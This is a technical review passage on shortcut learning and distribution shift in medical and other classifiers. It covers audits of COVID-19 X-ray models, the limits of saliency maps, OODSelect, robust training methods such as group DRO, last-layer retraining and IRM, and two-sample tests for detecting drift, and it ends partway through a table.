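The fraction measures how much the output $f$ changes when pixel $i$ changes slightly, at a point a random proportion $\alpha$ of the way from the reference to the image. The method multiplies this by the difference in the pixel's brightness between the image and the reference, then averages over many references. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted arrows, the image edges and the letters that mark left and right.

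Next, the researchers trained a pair of networks to make COVID-negative images look positive and positive ones look negative. Each network had to undo the other's changes, which discouraged unnecessary alterations. The generated images had cloudier or clearer lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they often also had different letters and borders. The original classifiers reliably assigned these images to the new class, so the changes must have included features the classifiers used. The researchers couldn't tell from this which features those were, because the networks changed many things at once.

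The most direct test was to change only one feature. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted chance of COVID-19 in the negative image rose from about one in a million to about 50 percent. In the positive image it fell only from above 99.9 percent to 98.8 percent, though this was still a large change in log odds, the scale the network uses. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None had a larger effect than the marker swap on the positive image, and only about four did on the negative one. These figures come from one pair of images, so they show that the markers could matter a great deal but not how much they mattered on average.

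### What saliency maps respond to

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, give a good reason to trust the swapped markers more than the maps. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three versions of the same photographs. In the first version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats, so it was a useful clue. In the second, it appeared on half of the animals of each kind, and the third had no watermarks.

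The networks trained with the useful watermark relied on it. Their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where the watermark appeared equally often on cats and dogs, while networks trained on such balanced images scored 0.89. A good explanation method should therefore give the watermark much more importance in the first group of networks than in the second.

Five popular methods for scoring the importance of each area of an image barely showed whether a network had learned from the useful or the balanced watermark. That difference in training explained only 2 to 3 percent of the variation in the importance they gave the watermark area, while the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45 to 67 percent. When a watermark was present, the methods gave that area about twice the image's average importance, even if the network had never seen a watermark in training. A simple edge-detecting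 filter with no access to the network also highlighted the watermark.

One possible reason is that the Expected Gradients formula includes the difference in brightness, so a bright letter on a dark background can get a high score even if the network is only slightly sensitive to that spot. When Clark and colleagues reversed the numerical code for brightness, so that bright pixels had low values, the networks were about as accurate as before. But two of the methods, including a close relative of Expected Gradients, gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it.

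The difference between the useful and the balanced watermark was consistently in the right direction, so the maps contained some information about the networks. But the difference was too small to help someone looking at a few images from one model. The experiments cover only five methods and simple image tasks.

In 2022 Julius Adebayo and colleagues planted artefacts in training images and confirmed that the trained networks relied on these artefacts. They then tested whether three types of explanation could reveal an artefact to someone who didn't know what to look for. The explanations were ineffective, especially for artefacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some attribution maps also made a network appear to rely on an artefact when it did not.

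The left-right markers in the COVID-19 images are bright and have sharp edges, so a saliency map might have highlighted them even if the networks had ignored them. Maps are therefore useful for identifying possible shortcuts, which an edit such as the marker swap can then test. But an edit can't find a shortcut that nobody has thought of. A pasted patch may also disturb a network just because it looks unnatural, so the random patches in the audit were important.

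### Shortcuts that survive external validation

The networks in the COVID-19 audit still did better than chance at the new hospitals, but they may not have done so by recognising disease. Some differences between the positive and negative images, including how patients were positioned, were the same in both datasets, so a network that learned them in one dataset could use them in the other. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of COVID-19. That is plausible, but they didn't measure how much of the remaining half came from shortcuts.

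External validation cannot detect a spurious feature that predicts the outcome equally well at the new site. Suppose two hospitals use portable X-ray machines for patients who are too weak to walk, and these machines produce 70 percent of the images of ill patients and 20 percent of the others. A network that recognises only the type of machine has an AUROC of 0.75 at both hospitals, so the external test shows no drop. The same network would do no better than chance at a third hospital that uses portable machines for everyone.

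Testing at more external sites helps only if their practices differ. Choosing a site where the suspected link is absent or reversed is more informative, as is comparing ill and healthy patients using only portable images. DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World that every hospital in a study should supply both positive and negative images. This stops a network from using the hospital as a clue to the diagnosis, but it could still use the portable machines as a clue within each hospital.

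### Accuracy on the line

Some researchers have hoped to predict which models will do best in new settings from their accuracy on data like the training data alone. In 2021 John Miller and colleagues compared many models on in-distribution and out-of-distribution data and found an almost systematic pattern, which they called "accuracy on the line". Models usually lost accuracy on the out-of-distribution data, but those with higher in-distribution accuracy also did better on the new data.

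The pattern holds for a set of models if some number $a$ and a small error $\epsilon$ satisfy

$$\left|\Phi^{-1}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)\big)-a\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f)\big)\right|\le\epsilon$$

for every model $f$. The function $\Phi^{-1}$, called the probit, stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent. An improvement from 98 to 99 percent counts about eleven times as much as one from 50 to 51. If $a$ is positive, the models lie near a rising line.

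If models rely on shortcuts, a plot of their accuracy in new settings against their accuracy in the training setting should slope downward. In the earlier example with two cues, the model that used the site marker did better in the training setting and worse elsewhere. Researchers seldom saw this pattern in real benchmarks, and some took this as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) showed in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that the choice of models can hide cases where better performance on familiar data goes with worse performance on new data. They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17, a set of tumour images from several hospitals, and retrained the last layer of each with ten random seeds and for one to ten passes through the data, which produced 1,000 models. They also trained 24,000 more with a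 method that pushes models to rely on different features.

Among models built from the same starting network, accuracy at the new hospital first rose with accuracy in the training setting and then fell. Large differences between the starting networks hid this reversal when the researchers plotted all ten groups together and kept only models trained for the same length of time. Many of the models came from an unusual training method, so they may not resemble what developers normally produce. But inverse relations also appeared, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets where the team used only standard methods. On those tasks, a developer who always keeps the model with the best score in the training setting will sometimes discard one that works better in the new setting.

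### How OODSelect works

A rising line can also hide a group of cases on which better models do worse. The invented results below show how.

| | Accuracy at home | All 100 new images | 30 of the new images | The other 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 70% | 60% | 74% |
| Model B | 85% | 74% | 50% | 84% |
| Model C | 90% | 78% | 40% | 94% |

Model C is the best choice on average but the worst for the group of 30. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents OODSelect, a way to search for such groups without knowing in advance what the cases have in common.

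The researchers first train many varied models on the same data (1,800 models for chest X-rays) and measure each model's accuracy on held-out data from the same source. They then run every model on every new image and record whether its prediction was correct. Finally, they choose a group size $S$ and look for the $S$ new images on which the models' accuracy has the lowest correlation with their accuracy on the held-out data.

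It is impossible to try every combination, so OODSelect gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the weights gradually to minimise

$$\text{corr}\left(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\,\text{acc}^{\,s}_{\text{OOD}}\right)+\lambda\left(S-\lVert s\rVert_1\right)^2.$$

Here $s$ is the list of weights and $\text{acc}^{\,s}_{\text{OOD}}$ is each model's accuracy on the weighted images. The second term is a penalty that keeps the total weight close to $S$. The researchers use 60 percent of the models for the search and another 20 percent to choose the best version of the result, then report the correlation for the remaining 20 percent.

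For the chest X-rays, the models learned from four datasets to tell whether an image showed any abnormality. The new data were 71,433 images from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital. The correlation between the models' accuracy on data from the original sources and their accuracy on all the new images was 0.85. But Salaudeen and colleagues found a subset of 55,000 new images, about three quarters of the total, on which the correlation was −0.46. On a subset of 50,000, it was −0.83.

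### Does the search find a subset whatever the data?

The line also reversed for models that the researchers had not used in their search for a subset of images. This is the best evidence that the search did not merely exploit luck in the first group of models, which could have happened with so many images to choose from. The reversal was weaker but still present when the researchers searched with some families of network and tested on different ones.

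The search also worked better on some tests than on others. For five of the researchers' seven tests, the table gives the largest subset that met their threshold, a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The rank correlation compares only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less.

| New data | Correlation, all cases | Subset size | Correlation on subset | Rank correlation on subset | Correlation on equally many of the hardest cases |
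|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 |
| Online comments | 0.98 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 |
| Tumour images, one hospital | 0.80 | 41% | −0.62 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Camera-trap images | 0.89 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 | −0.22 |
| Sketches of objects | 0.81 | 6% | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

With rank correlation, the conclusions of Salaudeen and colleagues stay the same for the chest X-rays, the online comments and the camera traps, but the sign changes for the tumour images and the sketches. They say that their conclusions don't change. A few unusual models may have produced the two reversals. The evidence is strongest for the online comments.

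Random subsets of the same size always kept a strong positive correlation in these five tests. This shows that looking at fewer images doesn't cause a reversal, but it provides little evidence about the effect of searching for one.

The comparison with the hardest cases is more useful because it tests whether OODSelect just collects images that are difficult or wrongly labelled. Wrong labels could produce a reversal without any shortcut, because a better model is more likely to give the true answer and have it counted as an error. For the 55,000 hardest chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.84, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the large subset.

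The comparison is less reassuring for smaller subsets. The correlation for the 1,000 hardest X-rays was exactly zero, probably because nearly every model got all of them wrong, leaving no variation to correlate. The correlation was −0.44 for the 7,500 hardest, compared with −0.98 for the same number of images chosen by OODSelect, but the overlap suggests that difficulty or labelling explains part of the effect. The tests therefore make chance an unlikely explanation for the chest X-ray result, but don't establish that shortcuts are the cause. The selected patients differed from the rest in sex, race and some diagnoses, and no single visible feature accounts for the subset.

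MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, a press article from the researchers' university, says that some of the best models at the first hospital were the worst on up to 75 percent of patients at the second. The paper reports correlations, which are a weaker claim. A correlation of −0.46 means that models with higher accuracy at the first hospital tended to have lower accuracy on the subset, but accuracy at the first hospital accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in their accuracy on the subset. It doesn't imply that the best model at the first hospital was the worst on the subset, or that it misdiagnosed 75 percent of the patients.

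OODSelect also needs labelled outcomes for the new data and up to 4,200 trained models. It is therefore better suited to auditing public benchmarks, for which the researchers have published their subsets, than to checking one model at one hospital.

### Finding the groups that a single model fails

A hospital with one model can start by checking the model's performance on the groups it already records. Harkness and colleagues did this and found that the COVID-19 models did better for men than for women. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods for finding unrecorded groups, GEORGE and Domino, which use a network's embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers that a network computes from an image before making a prediction, and similar images usually have similar embeddings. The methods cluster the embeddings to find groups with many errors, and a person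 then examines the images in those groups to work out what they share.

These searches can also find groups whose high error rates are due to chance. Suppose a model misclassifies 10 percent of all cases and someone divides the test set at random into 100 groups of 50. The worst group will typically have an error rate of about 22 percent. The developer should therefore describe the group in words, collect new cases that fit the description and measure the error again. If the high error rate was due to chance, the rate in the new cases will be about 10 percent.

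### Testing what an embedding contains

Other tools check whether embeddings contain information that the task shouldn't require, such as a patient's race. Cajas and colleagues' software, ShortKit-ML, combines more than 20 such methods. Many need only the embeddings, so a hospital can use them on a commercial model whose internal workings are secret.

The researchers first tried 12 of the methods on artificial embeddings that contained no shortcut. Three methods reported a shortcut every time, and five did at the largest size tested, 512 numbers per image. Anyone who relied on one of these methods alone would conclude that every model is biased. Requiring at least seven of the 12 methods to agree removed the false alarms, but this threshold also missed weak shortcuts, which only five methods reported.

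The results on real chest X-rays are harder to interpret. On one dataset, six to eight of 13 methods detected the patient's sex in the embeddings of seven networks. Without the three methods that always give a positive result, the count was three to five out of ten. On a second dataset, it was two or three out of ten. Even these counts may be too high. Another method that often gave positive results on the X-rays had raised false alarms every time when the embeddings had 512 numbers per image, and at least one of the networks produces 768.

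Even if the methods agree, the diagnosis may not depend on the patient's sex. Men's and women's chests differ, so a network that represents anatomy well will probably encode sex even if it never uses that information. Cajas and colleagues therefore treat a positive result as a reason to investigate further. The developer can then test the network's predictions by changing only the suspected feature in an image, or by comparing error rates between men and women with the same disease.

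## Training and adapting models to withstand shift

A developer who finds or expects a shortcut can change how the model learns. The methods differ mainly in what the developer has to know beforehand. Gains are most reliable when the developer knows what the spurious feature is and which cases have it. Other methods need data from several sites or unlabelled cases from the new site, and a few need only the ordinary training data.

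### Known groups

The standard test for methods that use known groups is Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made this dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95 percent of waterbirds appear on water and 95 percent of landbirds on land. The two bird types and two backgrounds form four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. A network that used only the background would classify about 95 percent of the training images correctly but misclassify every waterbird on land and every landbird on water.

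Ordinary training minimises the average loss, to which those 56 images contribute very little. Group-robust training instead minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\left[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\right].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $P_g$ for the distribution of cases in group $g$. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it while that group's loss is high, whereas importance weighting fixes the weights in advance. Sagawa and colleagues compared the two on MultiNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence contradicts another. The spurious feature is the presence of words such as "never". Worst-group accuracy was 66 percent with ordinary training, 65 percent with fixed weights that balanced the groups, and 78 percent with group-robust training.

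A large network can memorise the exceptions to a spurious correlation. The training loss is then close to zero in every group, so changing the objective is not enough, because there is almost no loss left to reduce. This happened on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the outcome is hair colour and the spurious feature is gender. With standard settings, worst-group accuracy was 41 percent for both ordinary and group-robust training. Sagawa and colleagues then penalised large weights much more heavily, so that the network could no longer fit every image. Worst-group accuracy rose to 87 percent with group-robust training but fell to 38 percent with ordinary training, because fitting the common groups lowered accuracy on the rare one.

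Group-robust training doesn't need perfect group labels. It still reached 79 percent on the original groups when the researchers replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes.

### Last-layer retraining

A network that classifies birds partly by their backgrounds may still have learned to recognise the birds themselves. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on images in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38 percent on ordinary test images, but 94 percent when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained only on birds against grey scored only slightly higher, at 95.5 percent. The first network's features were therefore good enough to identify the birds, but its last layer, which combines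 the features into a prediction, gave the background too much weight.

Kirichenko and colleagues propose training the network as usual, then replacing its last layer with a new one trained on a small held-out dataset in which every group is equally common. In that dataset the background does not predict the kind of bird, so using it would not make the new layer more accurate. The table compares worst-group accuracy for three methods, with average accuracy in brackets. The average weights each group by its frequency in the training data.

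| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group-robust training | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 75% (98%) | 91% (94%) | 93% (94%) |
| CelebA | 47% (95%) | 89% (93%) | 88% (91%) |
| MultiNLI | 66% (83%) | 78% (81%) | 75% (82%) |
| CivilComments (toxic online comments) | 56% (92%) | 70% (89%) | 70% (87%) |

Last-layer retraining does about as well as group-robust training and needs group labels only for the small dataset. Once the network has computed its features for each image, fitting a new last layer to 1.2 million images takes minutes on one graphics processor. Results were clearly worse when the small dataset consisted of images the network had already trained on, probably because the network already fits them almost perfectly.

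Retraining the last layer cannot add features that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on images of a digit above a car or truck, similar to those in the earlier experiments on simplicity bias. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in the original training data, a new last layer could not reliably identify the vehicle. When the digit and label didn't match in 1 percent of the training images, the retrained network did almost as well as one trained on the vehicles alone. A few counterexamples in the original training data can therefore make a large difference to whether retraining the last layer works.

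### Unknown or incomplete groups

Often nobody has labelled the groups, or the developer knows only some of them, so some methods try to infer the groups from a first model's mistakes. One of these, Just Train Twice, trains a second model with extra copies of the cases that the first one got wrong. It reached 87 percent accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group when its developers used group labels to choose its settings. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran it without those labels and got 71 percent, compared with 69 percent for ordinary training (*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*).

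On medical records, methods that give extra weight to hard cases sometimes greatly reduced worst-group accuracy. In an international registry of patients with heart attacks and related conditions, worst-group accuracy was 93 percent with ordinary training and 67 percent with Just Train Twice. On intensive care records, it was 72 percent with ordinary training and 38 percent with a method that concentrates on the cases with the highest loss. A likely reason is that many of the hardest medical cases are unpredictable or mislabelled, and don't belong to a neglected group that extra weight could help.

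Group-robust training is also risky when the developer doesn't know all the groups. Suppose ordinary training gives error rates of 5, 20 and 10 percent in three groups, but the developer knows only about the first two. Group-robust training would select a model with error rates of 12, 12 and 30 percent, because the worst error rate among the known groups falls from 20 to 12 percent. Gourabathina and colleagues proved that leaving out a group can cause this kind of harm, though it doesn't always.

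Their own method retrains less of the model. It finds the few directions in the network's embeddings along which low-confidence predictions concentrate, and adjusts the last layer only along those directions. This raised worst-group accuracy without any group labels, from 69 to 90 percent on Waterbirds and from 72 to 78 percent on the intensive care records. The method was the best or within a point of the best on all seven datasets. When the researchers gave the methods full group information, an older method did better on CelebA, by 89 to 85 percent. The researchers designed both the method and the comparison, so an independent test would be valuable.

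### Invariant risk minimisation

A developer with data from several hospitals may be able to identify spurious features without specifying them in advance, because their link to the outcome should vary between hospitals. Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, uses this idea.

Their main example is abstract, but it could describe a model that predicts the severity of an illness from a patient's exposure to a pollutant and the dose of a drug. Severity equals exposure plus the effect of other causes, which has variance $\sigma^2$. Doctors then set the dose equal to the severity, give or take a small error with variance 1. The formula with the lowest squared error is

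$$\text{severity}=\frac{1}{\sigma^2+1}\,\text{exposure}+\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}\,\text{dose}.$$

In a region where $\sigma^2$ is 10, the weights are 0.09 on exposure and 0.91 on dose; where $\sigma^2$ is 20, they are 0.05 and 0.95. Both formulas rely almost entirely on the dose, so their predictions would nearly double at a clinic that prescribed twice as much. If the model uses only exposure, the best weight is 1 in both regions, and it stays 1 whatever the doctors prescribe.

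Invariant risk minimisation looks for a representation $\Phi$ of the inputs on which a single final predictor $w$ is the best choice in every training environment $e$:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\sum_{e}R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

$R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. This problem is too hard to solve directly for a neural network, so in practice developers minimise

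$$\sum_{e}\left[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\rVert^2\right].$$

The penalty measures whether multiplying the model's output by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss in a given environment. If it would, the model isn't the best fit for that environment. $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight relative to accuracy.

The method fails if the environments are too similar. If the dose had the same relation to severity in every training region, it would look as stable as exposure. Splitting one hospital's data at random doesn't help either, because both halves contain the same shortcut. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that invariance carries over to new environments, but the number of training environments they need grows with the number of inputs. For example, the guarantee requires more than seven sufficiently different environments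 when 10 inputs are reduced to 5 features. They could not prove a similar guarantee for nonlinear models, although two environments were often enough in their experiments. If the core relation changes, as it may have when the online retailer launched its promotion, there is no stable relation for the method to find.

### DomainBed and later comparisons

By 2020 researchers had published dozens of methods for learning from several environments, but had tested them on different networks and chosen settings in different ways. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common test called DomainBed for *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They trained 45,900 networks with nine methods on seven image datasets, each time leaving out one environment for testing.

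Carefully tuned ordinary training averaged 67.0 percent accuracy in the new environments, while the specialised methods averaged between 65.5 and 67.2 percent. On Beery and colleagues' camera-trap pictures, ordinary training scored 47 percent at new sites and no other method scored more than 49 percent. On four datasets, ordinary training beat the best results that earlier papers had reported for specialised methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that their larger network, data augmentation and careful tuning were responsible. Some of the earlier gains therefore probably came from comparisons with weak baselines.

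On Colored MNIST, one of the DomainBed datasets, the benefit of invariant risk minimisation depended on how the researchers chose the training settings. A network has to sort handwritten digits into low and high, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a network that uses only shape can be right at most 75 percent of the time. The digits are red or green, and the colour matches the label in 80 percent of cases in one environment, 90 percent in another and 10 percent in a third. When the researchers chose settings with data from the training environments, ordinary training averaged 52.0 percent accuracy and invariant risk minimisation 51.8 percent. When they used labelled cases from the test environment, the scores were 58.5 and 70.2 percent. Invariant risk minimisation can therefore avoid relying on colour, but a developer without labels from the new site would not know which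 settings to use.

Later benchmarks support the main finding. In 2021 Pang Wei Koh and colleagues released WILDS, a collection of datasets with realistic shifts, such as between hospitals or camera traps. They found that specialised methods did not consistently beat ordinary training. In 2023 Josh Gardner and colleagues found that such methods could narrow the accuracy gap between old and new settings on tabular data, but reduced accuracy in the old setting.

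Results on decision-support data are a little more encouraging. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* compares methods on intensive care patients from four American regions, using each region in turn as the new setting. Ordinary training predicted death with an average AUROC of 0.852, and six published alternatives scored between 0.868 and 0.893. On the retailer's new customers, ordinary training scored 0.659 and the same alternatives between 0.660 and 0.670. The gains may have been smaller there because the promotion reversed the meaning of a discount, and most of these methods assume that relations between inputs and outcomes stay the same.

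The researchers also tried a version of robust training that prepares for changes in those relations. It scored 0.914 on the patients and 0.689 on the customers, the largest gains in the comparison, but the method is new and the results come from its designers' own tests on two datasets. Its score on the customers was also still below the 0.729 that an ordinary network reached before the retailer's promotion.

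### Feature alignment

A hospital that plans to adopt a model can often supply unlabelled records. Feature alignment uses them to learn features that have the same distribution at the old and new sites. In one common version, a second network learns to identify the site from the features, while the model learns features that prevent this. Another version matches the features' averages and correlations. Both reduce the distance between sites in Ben-David and colleagues' bound.

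If the features have the same distribution at both sites, however, the model must flag the same share of cases at both, which causes errors when the outcome is more common at one of them. In the earlier example, 20 percent of people at the clinic are ill, compared with 2 percent in the screening programme. A model that flags 20 percent of people at both is wrong about at least 18 percent of those in the screening programme. If it flags 2 percent at both, it misses illness in at least 18 percent of the people at the clinic. Whatever share the model flags, its error rates at the two sites add up to at least the difference in prevalence. Arjovsky and colleagues point out more generally that even a core feature can be more common in one environment than another, so matching distributions may enforce the wrong kind of invariance.

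The problem is worst when the site nearly determines the label. In the pneumonia study, the share of images labeled as pneumonia was 33 percentage points higher at Mount Sinai than at NIH, so a model using perfectly aligned features would have error rates at the two hospitals that add up to at least 33%. In the COVID-19 datasets where all the ill patients came from one source and all the others from another, removing everything that distinguishes the sources would also remove the signs of disease. Adding images of healthy patients from the first source would help, but adding more data with the same split would not.

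### Test-time adaptation

Test-time adaptation changes a model while it is in use, based on the unlabelled cases it receives. A simple form recalculates the averages that a network uses to centre and scale its internal signals. This works well when the sensor changes. For example, if a new scanner makes every image brighter, recentring can remove the difference. In 2020 Steffen Schneider and colleagues used this technique on blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged photographs, and it cut a standard network's error score from 77 to 62, on a scale where a well-known network from 2012 scores 100. Another form adjusts the model to make its predictions more confident. This helps if most of the predictions are already right, but it can entrench errors if they are wrong.

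This kind of adaptation can introduce errors when the frequency of the outcome changes. Suppose an internal signal averages +1 for ill people and −1 for healthy people, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group, and the model flags anyone above zero. In training, half the people were ill, so the overall average was zero. In a new batch where 10 percent are ill, the average is −0.8. Recentring the signal has the same effect as lowering the cut-off to −0.8, which raises the share of healthy people flagged from 2 to 34 percent, even though the model was working correctly before it adapted.

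A similar error occurs when site and label coincide. If one scanner serves only a COVID-19 ward, every image in its batches shows the disease, and recentring may remove signs of the disease along with the scanner's effect on brightness. In 2023 Shuaicheng Niu and colleagues found that test-time adaptation could also fail when batches were small or mixed several kinds of shift. Test-time adaptation is therefore safest when the developer has good reason to think only the measurements have changed. It also changes the model after the hospital has tested it.

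### Data augmentation

Augmentation adds altered copies of the training cases, such as images with different colours, crops or orientations. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as removing features. If the colours in tissue images vary at random during training, a network cannot rely on the shade of one laboratory's stain. The same alteration would harm a model that diagnoses inflamed skin, where redness is a core feature. Augmentation needs no extra data, but choosing the right alterations requires knowing which features should not matter.

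Sensible alterations are harder to choose for records in tables. In the comparison of decision-support data, mixing pairs of training cases raised the average AUROC from 0.852 to 0.881 for intensive care patients but only from 0.659 to 0.660 for the retailer's customers.

### Larger pretraining

Pretraining supplies better core features, but how much it helps depends on the task. Li and colleagues trained all their classifiers from scratch, and ordinary training reached 32 percent accuracy in the worst Waterbirds group. Kirichenko and colleagues' ordinary network, pretrained on ImageNet, reached 75 percent. The same comparison on CelebA shows no benefit, with worst-group accuracy of 51 percent from scratch and 47 percent after pretraining. The two teams tuned their networks differently, so the figures are only roughly comparable. A plausible explanation for the difference between the tasks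 is that ImageNet contains many photographs of birds, which help a network recognise them on any background, but pretraining on it doesn't address the shortage of blond men in CelebA.

There is little evidence on how these methods compare when they start from today's large models. Gourabathina and colleagues' 2026 comparison used ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, which date from 2015 and 2018. The tests of newer vision-language models described earlier suggest that the problem persists. Fine-tuning one of these models on counterexamples helped a great deal, consistent with the results of retraining on balanced data.

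### Generative classifiers

The generative classifiers of Li and colleagues require no group labels, extra environments or data from the new site. For images, they use a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from pictures. The classifier adds noise to the image, has the network remove the noise once for each possible label, and predicts the label that gives the smallest error.

This method also raised worst-group accuracy from 32 to 79 percent on Waterbirds, from 51 to 69 percent on CelebA and from 28 to 36 percent on satellite images from later years. The generative image models were much larger than the ordinary classifiers, but enlarging the classifiers did not help on Waterbirds. The objective itself made a difference on the online comments, where networks of the same design and size reached 61 percent worst-group accuracy with the generative objective and 36 percent with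 the ordinary one.

The 79 percent on Waterbirds is only slightly above the 75 percent that Kirichenko and colleagues got from an ordinary pretrained network, and well below the 93 percent they reached by retraining its last layer. A pretrained generative classifier might do better, but these experiments did not include one.

Generative classifiers also don't outperform ordinary classifiers on every kind of data. In simulations with one core and one spurious feature, a simple generative model made almost no use of the spurious feature when the core feature was very consistent. When the researchers made the core feature four times as variable, the generative model did worse than an ordinary classifier in both old and new settings. This could matter in medicine, because many clinical signs vary a great deal between patients with the same disease. The image models also have to process each picture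 many times, and Li and colleagues call the amount of computation this currently takes "impractically high".

### The cost of removing a spurious feature

A spurious feature is useful where its link to the outcome holds, so removing it usually lowers accuracy there. In the two-cue example, dropping the site marker lowers accuracy from 95 to 80 percent at the original hospital but raises it from 50 to 80 percent elsewhere. Keeping the marker gives fewer errors overall if more than two thirds of future patients come from the original hospital.

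The loss can be much larger. In the pollution example, where $\sigma^2$ is 10, the formula that uses the dose has an average squared error of 0.91, while a formula that uses only exposure has an error of 10, eleven times as high. If the model will stay in that region and prescribing is stable, giving up the dose would be hard to justify.

The loss in average accuracy also varies across real datasets. In the table of known groups, last-layer retraining lowered average accuracy by about 4 percentage points on Waterbirds and less than 1 point on MultiNLI. On a large set of chest X-rays, Gourabathina and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy from 42 to 75 percent, but average accuracy fell from 89 to 80 percent. That is 9 more errors for every 100 patients overall, but far fewer in the group that the original model served worst. Choosing between these models requires a judgement about who bears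 the errors and how serious they are. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* compares the loss to an insurance premium, a small sacrifice in normal conditions for protection in bad ones. The comparison fits when the loss is small, but here the model would make more errors on some patients in order to make fewer on others.

Some of the loss of accuracy may be avoidable. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) argues that penalties for instability can raise training error so much that the model does worse in both old and new settings. It proposes applying the penalty only to the extent that it doesn't raise training error. This should work well when the problem is underspecified, but it cannot help in the two-cue problem, where avoiding the marker always raises training error.

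A developer who expects to use a model at several sites, such as hospitals, can also train its features on data from all of them and let each site fit its own last layer to local labelled cases. Hospitals already do something similar when they tune the sepsis model to their own patients. With its own last layer, a clinic could use drug dose as a predictor without its prescribing habits affecting predictions elsewhere. Each site needs local outcome data to fit the layer, and a clinic that uses a feature like dose has to refit the layer when its prescribing changes.

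## Detecting shift after deployment

A clinic whose prescribing changes can refit its model only if someone notices the change. The most direct check is to compare recent predictions with what happened, but outcomes often arrive late. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of fraud, which may come to light only when a customer reports it, and loan default, which happens months after the lending decision. Other outcomes are never observed, such as whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and treatment can hide what would have happened to a patient without it. Teams therefore monitor the model's inputs and predictions, which they can see immediately.

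### Three tests for a change in the inputs

A two-sample test measures the difference between old and new cases, then calculates the probability of a difference at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. By convention, the test raises an alarm if this probability, called the p-value, is below 5 percent.

The simplest approach compares one input at a time. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the shares of old and new cases at or below each possible value and records the largest gap. If 40 percent of last year's patients were 60 or younger and 55 percent of this month's are, the largest gap is at least 15 percentage points. A model with 28 inputs needs 28 tests. If each test uses a 5 percent significance level, the inputs are independent, and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 76 percent. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance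 level by the number of tests, so the team reacts only to a p-value below 0.18 percent.

Testing inputs separately can miss a change in how they combine, for example if high blood pressure used to occur mainly in older patients and now occurs mainly in younger ones. A kernel two-sample test compares whole cases. It uses a function $\kappa$ that is close to 1 for two similar cases and close to 0 for two very different ones. If $x$ and $x'$ are old cases and $z$ and $z'$ are new ones, the test estimates

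$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[\kappa(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[\kappa(z,z')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[\kappa(x,z)].$$

This quantity, the squared maximum mean discrepancy, is zero if old and new cases resemble each other as much as they resemble cases from their own group. The team shuffles the labels "old" and "new" many times and recalculates the quantity each time to find out how large a value chance could produce.

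Another option is to train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones, then test it on cases it has not seen. If nothing has changed, it should do no better than a coin toss. With 20 test cases, it must get 15 right to rule out chance at the 5 percent level, but with 200 it needs only 115. The cases it most confidently labels as new can also help a person see what has changed.

### How the tests compared

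In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared these tests on handwritten digits and small photographs. They simulated shifts by adding noise, rotating and enlarging images, or removing images of one class, and altered between 10 and 100 percent of the images. The table shows the share of shifts each test detected, by number of new images available.

| Test | 20 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
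|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel at a time | 15% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
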